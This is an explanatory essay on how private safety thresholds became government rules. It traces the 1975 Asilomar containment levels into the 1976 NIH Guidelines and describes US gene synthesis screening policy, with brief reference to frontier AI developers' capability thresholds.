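# Private safety thresholds that became government rules: recombinant DNA, gene synthesis screening and frontier AI

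## What a safety threshold is and how a government can adopt one

A safety threshold is a stated point, or trigger, at which a specified safeguard becomes obligatory. For example, a nursery might have a rule that any child whose temperature reaches 38°C must go home. The temperature is the trigger, and going home is the safeguard. A promise to "take fever seriously" would not be a threshold, because nobody could tell from it when a child has to leave or whether the staff had broken their own rule.

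Governments write many such thresholds themselves, but sometimes the people who do the risky work write one first. In 1975, molecular biologists at a conference at Asilomar, California, sorted recombinant DNA experiments by risk and matched them with laboratory precautions. In 2009, companies that make DNA to order wrote common rules for checking orders before shipping them. Since 2023, several AI developers have published levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to guard a model more closely. These thresholds are private in the sense that they were written outside government, though not always by businesses. A government adopts a private threshold when it uses it in anything from a recommendation to a criminal statute.

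### Recombinant DNA, synthetic DNA and the lists that already exist

Recombinant DNA is genetic material from different organisms that a laboratory has joined into one molecule. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, describes how researchers in the 1970s hoped to use the technique to make bacteria that produce insulin, but were terrified of creating a disease by accident. Their answer was containment, which means both using sealed rooms and equipment to keep an organism in and using organisms too weak to survive outside. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the conference joined a trigger to a safeguard by settling on the principle that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

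In 1975, a biologist had to start with DNA from an organism. Now a customer can send a sequence, written as a string of letters, to a DNA synthesis company, which builds the molecule chemically and ships it. Laboratories routinely order DNA this way for research. The worry is that a rare customer could order a published sequence from a dangerous virus without needing a sample of the virus.

The letters stand for nucleotides, the four kinds of chemical unit that make up a DNA chain. DNA usually consists of two chains, with each nucleotide in one paired to a nucleotide in the other, so biologists measure double-stranded DNA in base pairs and a single strand in nucleotides. A piece of 200 base pairs is 200 letters long, not 400. Many sellers supply only oligonucleotides, or "oligos", which are single strands usually much shorter than 200 nucleotides. Genes are commonly hundreds or thousands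 of base pairs long, and the whole genome of the smallpox virus has about 185,000. A screening rule has to state the shortest dangerous stretch that a company must be able to detect, known as the screening window. With a window of 200 base pairs, the company has to recognise a piece roughly a thousandth the length of the smallpox genome. Shortening the window to 50 makes a dangerous piece harder to hide but false alarms more likely.

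US law already controls some of what a customer might order. The select agent list names pathogens and toxins that the Secretary of Health and Human Services or the Secretary of Agriculture has designated as a severe threat. A short guide from the biosafety association EBSA, *Federal Select Agents Program (FSAP)* (2020), gives as common examples the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and bubonic plague, and the toxin ricin. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers any listed agent, and it must admit inspectors. The Federal Select Agent Program reports 196 inspections in 2024. The list also includes some DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the genomes of some listed viruses, and the sequences that encode some listed toxins, are themselves select agents.

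A separate list, the Commerce Control List, covers exports. It names pathogens and toxins that a company may need a licence to send abroad, and genes from them that could confer or increase the ability to cause disease. The Commerce Department revises the list to follow the Australia Group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) describes the group as a forum of 42 countries and the European Union that maintain export controls on a list of chemicals, biological agents and related equipment.

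Neither list requires a company to check what it is making. Epstein and colleagues, citing the 2024 edition of the industry's own protocol, note that no law required a company to screen its orders, yet a company that supplied a controlled sequence to an unauthorised customer was liable for it. Gene synthesis screening, the practice of checking both the order and the customer before making or shipping anything, developed under these conditions. When the companies wrote their 2009 protocol, they took their trigger largely from the public lists and treated a sequence as a biosecurity hazard only if it came from an agent that the United States or the European Union already regulated.

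### Four forms of adoption

A government's mildest option is to repeat a private rule as advice. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has done this for gene synthesis screening since 2010. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary of the current guidance by the department's preparedness office (ASPR), HHS recommends that sellers verify who is receiving a dangerous sequence and that everyone involved keep records of its transfer. The guidance is not binding, and a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. If the DNA a company ships turns out to be a select agent, the company is in serious trouble for breaking the select agent regulations, not for ignoring the guidance. Epstein and colleagues report that the federal working group chose guidance because officials could update it as the science advanced and would not have to build a regulatory apparatus to run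 it.

A funding condition is a rule that binds only those who take government money, and the government enforces it by withholding the money. The rules for recombinant DNA research that grew out of Asilomar work this way. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest federal funder of life-science research, issued them in 1976 as the NIH Guidelines. In a training presentation, NIH tells researchers that "guidelines" does not mean "optional", because compliance is a term and condition of the grant. NIH explains in a brochure for investigators that once an institution receives NIH money for research of this kind, every researcher there must comply, including those whose own projects NIH does not fund. The rules do not bind a company that takes no NIH money.

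For synthetic DNA, the government uses the same device indirectly, because it mostly funds the people who buy DNA and not the firms that sell it. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a framework that required recipients of federal life-science money to buy only from sellers that screened. The White House replaced it in November 2026 with a stricter framework based on the same principle. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the penalties. A recipient who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rule and its penalties apply only to buyers. A seller that declines to screen loses its federally funded customers,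 but a seller with no such customers is unaffected.

A government can also require each firm to write, publish and follow a rule of its own. Such a law binds every firm within its scope, whether or not the firm takes public money. A firm breaks the law if it has no rule or departs from the one it wrote. The select agent regulations are partly similar. The CDC (2002), the federal public health agency, required laboratories that hold select agents to have safety, security and emergency response plans. For violations of the regulations, CDC's *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance* lists suspension or loss of the laboratory's registration and civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. Unlike a rule that a firm must publish, however, a security plan is not a public document, and the regulators decide what subjects it has to cover. Where a law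 leaves the content entirely to the firm, the firm can comply fully with a weak rule or rewrite a threshold it finds inconvenient.

Finally, lawmakers can write the threshold into law, which binds everyone in the jurisdiction. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, and defined the virus to include derivatives with more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. The penalties are fines of up to $2 million and imprisonment from 25 years to life. Congress set the 85 percent figure itself rather than adopting a private threshold, but the case shows that a threshold in a statute can be hard to correct. Vaccinia, the related virus used as the smallpox vaccine, arguably passes the 85 percent mark too, and in 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended repeal for that reason.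 Changing the number in a statute takes another vote of the legislature, whereas an agency can correct its guidance by issuing a new edition. Local lawmakers can also act. *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up its own recombinant DNA regulations just as NIH was issuing the national ones.

Rules do not always move through the four forms from advice towards law. The NIH Guidelines have remained a funding condition for fifty years, and an executive order withdrew the 2024 screening framework about a year after its first release.

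### The number, the procedure and the judgement

A government can adopt the number in a private threshold, the procedure for applying it, or the judgements that result, and it can take any one of these without the others. A health ministry that wanted to use the nursery's fever rule, for example, could copy the figure of 38°C. It could copy the routine, which covers which thermometer to use, who takes a second reading and when to ring the parents. Or it could accept the nursery's judgement that a particular child did or did not have a fever on a particular morning.

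The most prominent number in gene synthesis screening is the screening window, which HHS set at 200 base pairs in 2010 and at 50 nucleotides in 2023. The procedure covers which databases a company searches, when a human expert reviews a match, what the company asks the customer, and how long it keeps the answers. The final step is a judgement about whether the sequence is dangerous or the customer has no good reason to want it, which a database match does not settle. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security has advised that a gene that would otherwise fall under the export entry for genetic elements is excluded if it is known to be incapable of any biological function, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence on a given mutation is good enough.

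Governments have often adopted a threshold's number and procedure but left the judgement largely to the institutions and companies that the rules cover. Under the NIH Guidelines, a biosafety committee at the researcher's own institution reviews most of the work. Under the 2024 screening framework, sellers attested to their own compliance. The November 2026 policy moves part of the judgement into government. According to NTI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern, and will test the screening tools and the suppliers.

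The distinction matters because the three differ greatly in how hard they are for outsiders to check. Anyone can read a number. An inspector with access to the records can see whether a company followed its procedure. An outsider who wants to check a judgement needs the same evidence and expertise as the person who made it, and often has neither. An AI developer is making a judgement when it announces that its own model has or has not reached a dangerous level of ability.

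### Scientists and companies as authors

By Cobb's account, about 150 people came to Asilomar. Most were scientists, and the rest included representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the meeting, which individual scientists organised, with a treaty between states. Most of the participants did publicly funded research, so when NIH attached rules to its grants, it bound much the same community that had drafted them, as well as their grant-funded rivals. A scientist who built the expensive laboratory did not have to compete with American NIH grantees doing the same experiment on an open bench.

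The scientists still had a stake in the outcome. They wanted to do the experiments, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* notes that the conference focused more on the conditions under which the research should proceed than on whether it should happen at all. They also stood to gain from acting first, and *Pathogen Security* credits their initiative with preventing restrictive legislation.

Companies competing for the same orders wrote the screening rules. Screening has become a larger share of their total costs because the price of making DNA has fallen steadily while the experts who review suspicious matches remain expensive. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, writing from inside a synthesis company, says that a provider that skips screening may win the order. A few careful firms also cannot prevent the harm on their own, since a customer they all refuse needs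 to find only one careless seller. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* makes this point about suppliers in loosely regulated countries, and it also holds within a single country.

A company that already screens therefore has a commercial reason, besides any concern for safety, to want the government to bind its competitors. According to NTI, major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the entire domestic market. Their support is good evidence that a firm can afford to comply. It is much weaker evidence that the threshold is set at the right level, because a company gains when its existing practice becomes compulsory, whether or not that practice is strict enough. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, among the risks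 of making screening a legal requirement.

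## 1973 to 1976: the Asilomar containment levels become the NIH Guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry foreign genes into animal cells. He and his student Janet Mertz also wanted to find out whether the virus's DNA would reproduce inside *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed the bacterial part of the work. Donald Fredrickson directed NIH when it issued the Guidelines, so his history is partly an account of his own decisions.

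### The letter and the pause

Berg could postpone his own experiment, but within two years many other laboratories could use the technique. In 1972 a doctoral student working under Herbert Boyer in San Francisco isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut with it will readily join. Peterson (2010) explains in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that this made gene splicing much easier. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford then used the enzyme on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome and can pass to one another. They joined two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*.

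Boyer described the work in the summer of 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire. Somebody exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, the participants who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to set up a committee that could recommend guidelines. They also voted to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* that September.

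The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for one day in April 1974. Their letter appeared in July with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer and Cohen, whose experiments had caused the alarm. It contained four proposals. Scientists everywhere should defer two types of experiment: making plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They should think carefully before linking animal DNA to a plasmid or to a phage, which is a virus that infects bacteria. The director of NIH should appoint a committee to oversee research on the hazards and write guidelines. Finally, the scientists involved should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

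The pause was voluntary, and scientists reacted to it differently. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his own experiments of the first type and arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection for Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, complained in *Nature* that the letter was pompous. The version printed there was missing a word, and he had read it as a ban on research he had been doing for years.

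The pause was a crude safety threshold. The type of experiment triggered it, and the only safeguard was not doing the experiment. The pause was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, but the signatories gave no test for either. The conference therefore took on the job of working out what precautions would be good enough.

NIH acted on the third proposal by establishing its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) on 7 October 1974. When the scientists met at Asilomar four months later, the government already had a committee with instructions to write guidelines, because scientists had asked for one.

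### Three reports and an overnight draft

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. The Academy sponsored it, NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for it, and Berg drew up the final guest list. Three working groups brought draft recommendations, which differed greatly from one another.

The group on plasmids and phages, led by Richard Novick, brought a long, cautious document with detailed rules for many classes of experiment. The group on animal viruses had misunderstood the schedule and wrote its two-page report the night before the opening. All but one of its members proposed handling most experiments under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderately dangerous tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented and asked the others to wait for safer carriers. All the members later signed an amended report that called for both physical and biological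 containment. The third group, which dealt with DNA from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, proposed three hazard classes with subclasses and put all "shotgun" experiments in the highest. In a shotgun experiment, a researcher cuts up an organism's whole genome and inserts the pieces into bacteria without knowing which genes they carry. The proposal dismayed researchers who would have had to find space in one of the few high-containment laboratories.

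None of the groups could calculate the risks. Fredrickson points out that they proposed to restrict the experiments that would have supplied the answers. So the groups ranked hazards by plausible argument. DNA from warm-blooded animals, for instance, seemed more likely than DNA from frogs or flies to contain a hidden virus that could infect people.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed a way around the shortage of secure laboratories. On the second afternoon he led a session on biological containment, which meant building bacteria, plasmids and phages that could not survive if they escaped. The idea was not entirely new, but it caught on at once. A group of phage researchers worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer phage on paper.

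The following evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation. One of them, Roger Dworkin, suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over their research. By Fredrickson's account, this made the participants more determined to show that scientists could finish what they had begun. Clearly they wanted to write the rules before somebody else did, as well as to make the research safe.

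The organising committee spent that night drafting its *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings*, which defined three levels of containment (low, moderate and high) and described them as an adaptation of the National Cancer Institute's safety standards. The rules the government later adopted therefore came partly from the government itself. The institute, a government body, had written the laboratory descriptions for work on tumour viruses. The scientists matched those laboratories to types of recombinant DNA experiment and added the requirement for weakened organisms.

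On the last morning, Brenner pressed for a vote on a proposition that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. It passed overwhelmingly. Participants argued over particular hazard levels until lunch, when Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole document. About four people opposed it, including James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Cohen, who objected to supporting something whose wording he had not seen.

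His objection had some force, because the wording did change. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that they redrafted the text to reflect the votes taken on the final morning and comments that participants sent in later. The published version had four levels instead of three. It also moved the cloning of toxin genes from the high-risk category to a list of experiments that nobody should do yet.

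### The published scale

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the final version that June. Each level included the precautions of the levels below it. In the table, "host" means the bacterium or cell that receives the foreign DNA, and "vector" means the plasmid or virus that carries it in. The last column gives NIH's 1976 name for the corresponding type of laboratory.

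| Asilomar level | Laboratory precautions | Host and vector | Example of an experiment | NIH name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating or smoking, laboratory coats, prompt disinfection | Existing ones | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | P1 |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that throws up droplets | Existing ones, then safer ones as they appear | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | P2 |
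| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Ones with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory | Cloning unidentified pieces of mammal or bird DNA | P3 |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste | Ones that have passed rigorous tests | Adding drug resistance to a virulent human pathogen | P4 |

Researchers were to defer experiments that ranked above the scale. They were not to clone DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than 10 litres of culture if the recombinant DNA in it could make a harmful product. The volume limit was one of the few numbers in the statement.

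Most of the other triggers depended on the researcher's own assessment. If an experiment involved genes that might make an organism more dangerous, the statement called for "moderate or high" containment without saying which. Berg and colleagues described the assignments as provisional and expected to raise or lower them as evidence came in. They also made each investigator responsible for deciding whether special circumstances called for more containment than the statement suggested. This was reasonable for a first attempt in a field with almost no data, but two scientists acting in good faith could choose different containment levels for the same experiment, and no outsider was responsible for checking who was right.

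### Sixteen months of drafting

The RAC held its first meeting in San Francisco immediately after the conference. Fredrickson dates the meeting to 28 February, the day after the closing vote. The date 26 February also appears in the records, but the conference was still in session that day. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) also places the meeting after the conference. The committee recommended that NIH use the Asilomar recommendations until it could write something more specific, and NIH accepted. According to Fredrickson, the committee adopted the provisional statement, so the government took up the scientists' thresholds about a day after the vote and more than three months before the finished text appeared in print.

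The committee's membership helps explain this speed. Eleven of the thirteen people on its first roster, counting its executive secretary, appear in Fredrickson's list of Asilomar attendees. The people who recommended the rules at Asilomar were largely the same people who received them on the committee.

This first adoption was advisory. NIH later wrote that until June 1976 the only restrictions on the research were voluntary, and that a scientist who ignored the Asilomar rules faced no sanction.

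The more specific rules went through three drafts. A subcommittee under David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote the first. The full committee turned it into a second draft at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975, and many letters of criticism followed. Most of the critics thought the rules too lax, while others thought them too strict. A new subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter wrote a third draft. In December the committee met at La Jolla, California, with all three versions laid out line by line, and voted item by item, often adding new material. It sent the result to Fredrickson for a decision.

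Fredrickson then consulted the public, which the Asilomar organisers had not done. On 9 and 10 February 1976 he held a public meeting of his own advisory committee, added people with backgrounds in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and invited public witnesses to speak. He asked them whether the proposed rules struck the right balance between scientists' responsibility to the public and their freedom to pursue new knowledge.

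*Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a working paper that sets comments beside the draft text, shows how much the commentators disagreed. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had been at Asilomar, thought the draft missed the main danger. He argued that organisms would escape sooner or later and that nobody could recall them, whereas a manufacturer can stop making DDT. He wanted researchers to replace *E. coli* with a microbe that had no connection to humans or other animals. Berg replied that biologists knew *E. coli* better than any alternative, which made it the best candidate for safe redesign, and that one could tell equally frightening stories about any other organism.

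Peter Barton Hutt, a lawyer, objected that physical containment depends on people following instructions, and people make mistakes. He would have relied on it only where there was no risk at all. For anything else he wanted biological containment, and he asked whether a two-year limit on using ordinary strains would force researchers to develop weakened ones. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, doubted that the two lowest levels deserved to be called containment.

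The ethicist Daniel Callahan argued that, with the hazards so uncertain, policy should lean towards the people who were worried. He thought the research commendable but saw no moral obligation to do it, while there was an obligation to do no harm. He still found the draft reasonable and prudent. Because he had no experiments waiting, his approval is better evidence for the draft than that of the molecular biologists who did.

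The RAC considered selected objections in April. NIH issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976 and published them in the *Federal Register* two weeks later. It kept *E. coli* and all four levels of laboratory containment. Fredrickson did not wait for the environmental review that federal law normally requires before such an action. NIH argued that months of delay would leave the research under weaker rules and make an escape more likely.

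### Two scales instead of one

NIH kept the four grades of laboratory, the ranking of DNA by how closely its source is related to humans, and the principle that containment should match estimated risk. The main structural change was to grade the laboratory and the host organism separately. Each Asilomar level had combined the two, so a moderate-risk experiment needed both a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. The Guidelines instead specified a combination of laboratory grade and organism grade for each experiment.

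NIH graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and filled in details that the Asilomar statement had left out. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary room with open benches, and the public could walk through. A P2 laboratory needed an autoclave (a pressurised-steam steriliser) somewhere in the building. A P3 laboratory had to be separate from public areas, with air flowing inwards from the corridor. Staff there had to do all work on open vessels inside safety cabinets. A P4 laboratory had to be a separate building or a completely isolated zone with sealed walls, floors and ceilings, where staff handled the organisms through gloves attached to gas-tight cabinets. Few such facilities existed in the United States.

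The levels EK1 to EK3 graded the organism and were named after *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain descended from a sample taken from a hospital patient in the 1920s. Most existing combinations of K-12 with a suitable plasmid or phage counted as EK1. The case for trusting them rested partly on feeding experiments in which people and calves swallowed large doses of K-12 and the bacteria usually failed to settle in the bowel. Because this result might not hold for people taking antibiotics, which disrupt the normal gut bacteria, the drafters advised them to stay away from the work until seven days after treatment ended.

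For EK2, the committee required researchers to alter the host, the vector or both so that no more than one in 100 million host cells (10⁻⁸) could preserve the foreign DNA, either by surviving or by passing it to another bacterium, under conditions that imitate the natural environment. An EK2 system qualified as EK3 once further tests in animals and other realistic surroundings had independently confirmed its containment.

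The drafters expected that a worker who accidentally swallowed some of the culture would take in a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. At the EK2 survival rate of 10⁻⁸, the expected number out of 1,000 bacteria that could perpetuate the foreign DNA is 0.00001, or one for every 100,000 such accidents. But a dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so 10 litres hold about 10¹³, and the same survival rate would leave as many as 100,000. A limit on volume therefore made sense even for weakened strains.

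The two scales also let researchers substitute one kind of protection for the other. NIH estimated that safety cabinets could cut a worker's exposure by a factor of up to 10,000. If a laboratory barrier and a biological barrier fail independently, their effects multiply, so a stronger biological barrier can make up for a weaker laboratory barrier. For shotgun experiments with primate DNA in *E. coli*, the Guidelines required either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host. The Asilomar statement had recommended a moderate-risk laboratory and a host with demonstrably restricted growth, which is roughly P3 with EK2. NIH had therefore raised the requirement by one level and let researchers choose whether to apply the increase to the laboratory or the host. Neither option was easy in 1976, when P4 space was scarce and the weakened strains were still in development.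 NIH acknowledged that many experiments it permitted would have to wait for facilities or approved organisms.

At Asilomar, the scientists who wanted to use a weakened strain had taken responsibility for testing it. Under the Guidelines they had to submit their evidence to the RAC, which had to certify the strain before any experiment of moderate or high risk could begin. The drafters suggested a demanding test. A researcher would mix the weakened host, which carries a plasmid with an easily detected gene, with a second strain that is good at transferring plasmids and a third that readily receives them. The mixture would grow without thymine and diaminopimelic acid, two nutrients that the weakened host needs but can no longer make. The researcher would then track the marker gene over time to see whether it survived in any of the three strains. Philip Leder, a molecular biologist, reported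 during the review of the draft that he had built a system intended to meet the EK2 standard, that tests were under way and that he expected to apply for certification soon.

### How much stricter the Guidelines were

NIH called the Asilomar rules considerably less stringent and less detailed than its own. It was right about the detail, but it chose a poor example to show the difference in stringency. The example was an experiment that puts a segment of SV40 that does not cause cancer into an *E. coli* plasmid. NIH claimed that the Asilomar statement's wording would allow this with minimal containment, whereas the Guidelines required P3 or P4.

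The published statement does not support this. Berg and colleagues assigned such purified segments to moderate-risk laboratories, and would have allowed low-risk laboratories only once safer hosts became available. A separate clause let researchers clone purified, non-toxic DNA with a known function in low-risk laboratories, but even if that clause applied, the level would not be minimal. Moderate risk corresponds to P3, so NIH either left the laboratory requirement unchanged or raised it by one step, not the two or three steps it reported. NIH gave that figure in a document defending its decision, and a larger gap made the decision look more necessary.

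The list of forbidden experiments shows a clearer tightening. Under the Asilomar statement, a researcher with a good enough laboratory could have extended the drug resistance of a human pathogen. The RAC's draft banned giving a microbe resistance it was not known to acquire naturally, if this might compromise a drug's use in medicine or agriculture. NIH's account of the biology helps explain why resistance received special treatment. Foreign genes are usually a burden, so an escaped bacterium that carries them should lose out to its wild competitors. NIH calculated that a strain growing 10 percent more slowly would fall from 90 percent of a population to one in a million in about 200 generations, or little more than a week at one generation an hour. A gene for drug resistance can reverse that disadvantage wherever the drug is in use.

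The committee also proposed a ban on some work with plant pathogens, and NIH prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. NIH was more flexible than the scientists had been in one respect, as it kept the 10-litre limit for cultures with harmful products but allowed the RAC to approve exceptions.

The Guidelines were precise, but NIH admitted that confidence in them rested essentially on scientists' judgement, that the hazards were speculative, and that nobody knew of a case in which recombinant DNA techniques had created a dangerous organism. The figure of one in 100 million was a standard that a laboratory could test, not an estimate of the chance that someone would fall ill.

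### Enforcement through grants

The Guidelines governed all recombinant DNA research that NIH supported, in its own laboratories and elsewhere, and the penalty for breaking them was loss of the grant or contract. NIH argued that some penalty was necessary because compliance with the Asilomar rules, though high, would probably decline with time. The agency spent years afterwards considering how to extend the rules to companies and researchers it did not fund. In 1976 it could report only that some groups outside the federal government had indicated they would comply voluntarily with reasonable rules.

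NIH considered asking Congress to write the containment rules into a statute, or asking the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to enforce them in every workplace it covered. Either would have bound everybody. NIH objected that legislation would take a long time and be hard to revise, and the rules would certainly need revision as knowledge grew.

NIH planned to check compliance through its existing grant system. The applicant would assess the containment an experiment required. A biohazards committee at the applicant's institution would certify the arrangements, and the NIH panel that reviewed the project's scientific merit would independently assess the containment. A new NIH office would then clear the award, and disputes could go up to NIH's deputy director for science. Researchers would have to stop any parts of their current projects that did not comply, but they could ask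 the RAC for permission to keep using material they had made under the Asilomar rules.

Much of this procedure also has a precedent in the conference papers. The fifth of the provisional statement's six sections outlined a model for American universities. A local committee would rate each laboratory, the scientist would attach the rating to a grant application, and the reviewers would decide whether it matched the hazard. They could refer doubtful cases to the NIH committee. The participants never discussed this section, and the organisers dropped it from the published statement because it applied mainly to the United States, but they attached an outline of it to their report to the Academy. The section shows that the scientists had thought about enforcement through funding from the beginning, although the published statement contained no enforcement measures. NIH did not necessarily copy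 the model, since any system built on grants would probably have involved the institution and the reviewers.

### The public, ethics and deliberate misuse

Critics objected during the Asilomar conference that its agenda was too narrow. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists. The signatories included bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, among them Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. They did not believe that molecular biologists alone could regulate the technology wisely, and they wanted the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

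Peterson describes a wider division among scientists of the period, between radicals and reformists. Both groups wanted open discussion of genetic modification. The radicals also wanted the public to help decide which research scientists should do and under what conditions. The reformists thought scientists should take the lead in proposing policy, because they had the expertise to weigh the risks against the benefits. The Asilomar organisers acted on the reformists' view.

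Berg and colleagues did not answer the critics' letter point by point, so their reply has to be inferred from what they wrote about attendance. They said they had limited the numbers so that participants could discuss the science effectively and analyse the risks as frankly as possible. They had invited people who were doing or planning the research, along with experts who could help assess its hazards. They could also point out that ethical and legal concerns were one of the five subjects on the programme, and that reporters attended throughout. When David Baltimore opened the conference, he told the audience that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

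This is a good reason to keep a technical meeting small, since a consumer advocate would not have helped design a better phage. But the participants also decided how much risk was acceptable for laboratory cleaners, neighbours and anyone else who might be infected, and their expertise in phages gave them no special authority to decide that. The session on law and ethics did not make up for the lack of outsiders. By Fredrickson's account, the lawyers spoke mostly about regulation and liability, although Daniel Singer, who chaired the panel, reminded the scientists that the benefits and risks were social as well as scientific and that the public was paying. Fredrickson's hearing let outsiders into the process a year later, after the RAC had already voted on three drafts.

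Deliberate misuse received even less attention, and the published statement does not mention it. According to Peterson, fear of biological weapons was prominent in the 1950s and 1960s but was fading by the early 1970s, as the United States and the Soviet Union made progress towards a ban. Baltimore raised the matter after the conference. In July 1975 the general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told him in a letter that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, covered recombinant DNA made for use in them. NIH cited the letter in a single paragraph on misuse and called discussion of theft by saboteurs hypothetical and difficult. The treaty dealt with governments, and the Guidelines relied on everyone in a laboratory trying to keep the organisms contained, so an individual who wanted to cause harm could still take one out of a P4 laboratory.

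## 1976 to the present: the NIH Guidelines reach companies and are relaxed

The June 1976 Guidelines did not bind drug companies that had no NIH grant to lose. Over the next six years, senators, federal agencies, city councils and NIH itself tried to extend the rules beyond NIH grantees, while many biologists came to think the rules were too strict.

### The limits of existing law

In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy wrote to President Gerald Ford, urging him to explore every possible way of making all researchers follow the Guidelines. NIH had asked its parent department in May to seek the president's help but had heard nothing from the White House, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Ford wrote to the agencies in September, and an interagency committee met soon afterwards. The agencies that funded research readily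 agreed to apply the Guidelines to it.

Two of these agencies reserved the right to deviate from the rules, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. The Department of Defense reserved it for reasons of national security, and the National Science Foundation for cases where it interpreted the rules differently. The Foundation relied on an ambiguous passage in the Guidelines to approve funding for an experiment with a yeast species that NIH had not certified. NIH later rewrote the passage, and by 1980 the Department of Defense had dropped its exception.

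Companies were harder to regulate. In March 1977 the interagency committee concluded that no existing statute, or combination of statutes, would clearly cover all recombinant DNA research. Workplace safety law did not cover hypothetical risks. The Toxic Substances Control Act covered "chemical substances", but the Environmental Protection Agency gave conflicting answers about whether these could include living organisms. On December 9, 1977, its administrator wrote that Congress had surely not intended this, but on December 23 the agency announced that the definition did not exclude life forms.

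The broadest candidate was section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the health secretary make regulations to stop communicable diseases from spreading. Two environmental groups petitioned for its use in November 1976, and Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson III suggested it again in May 1978. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that the department's lawyers thought the secretary might exceed his authority by using it. Most of these laws let officials act once they had evidence of a danger, but the scientists had written containment levels because they could not tell whether there was one. The committee therefore recommended a new law.

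### The Cambridge review board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, acted faster than Congress. In the summer of 1976 its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, led a campaign to ban recombinant DNA research, and the city council imposed a pause. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the pause covered work at levels P3 and P4 and was to last six months. But Chira describes a three-month pause on all recombinant DNA research, which the council extended by four months.

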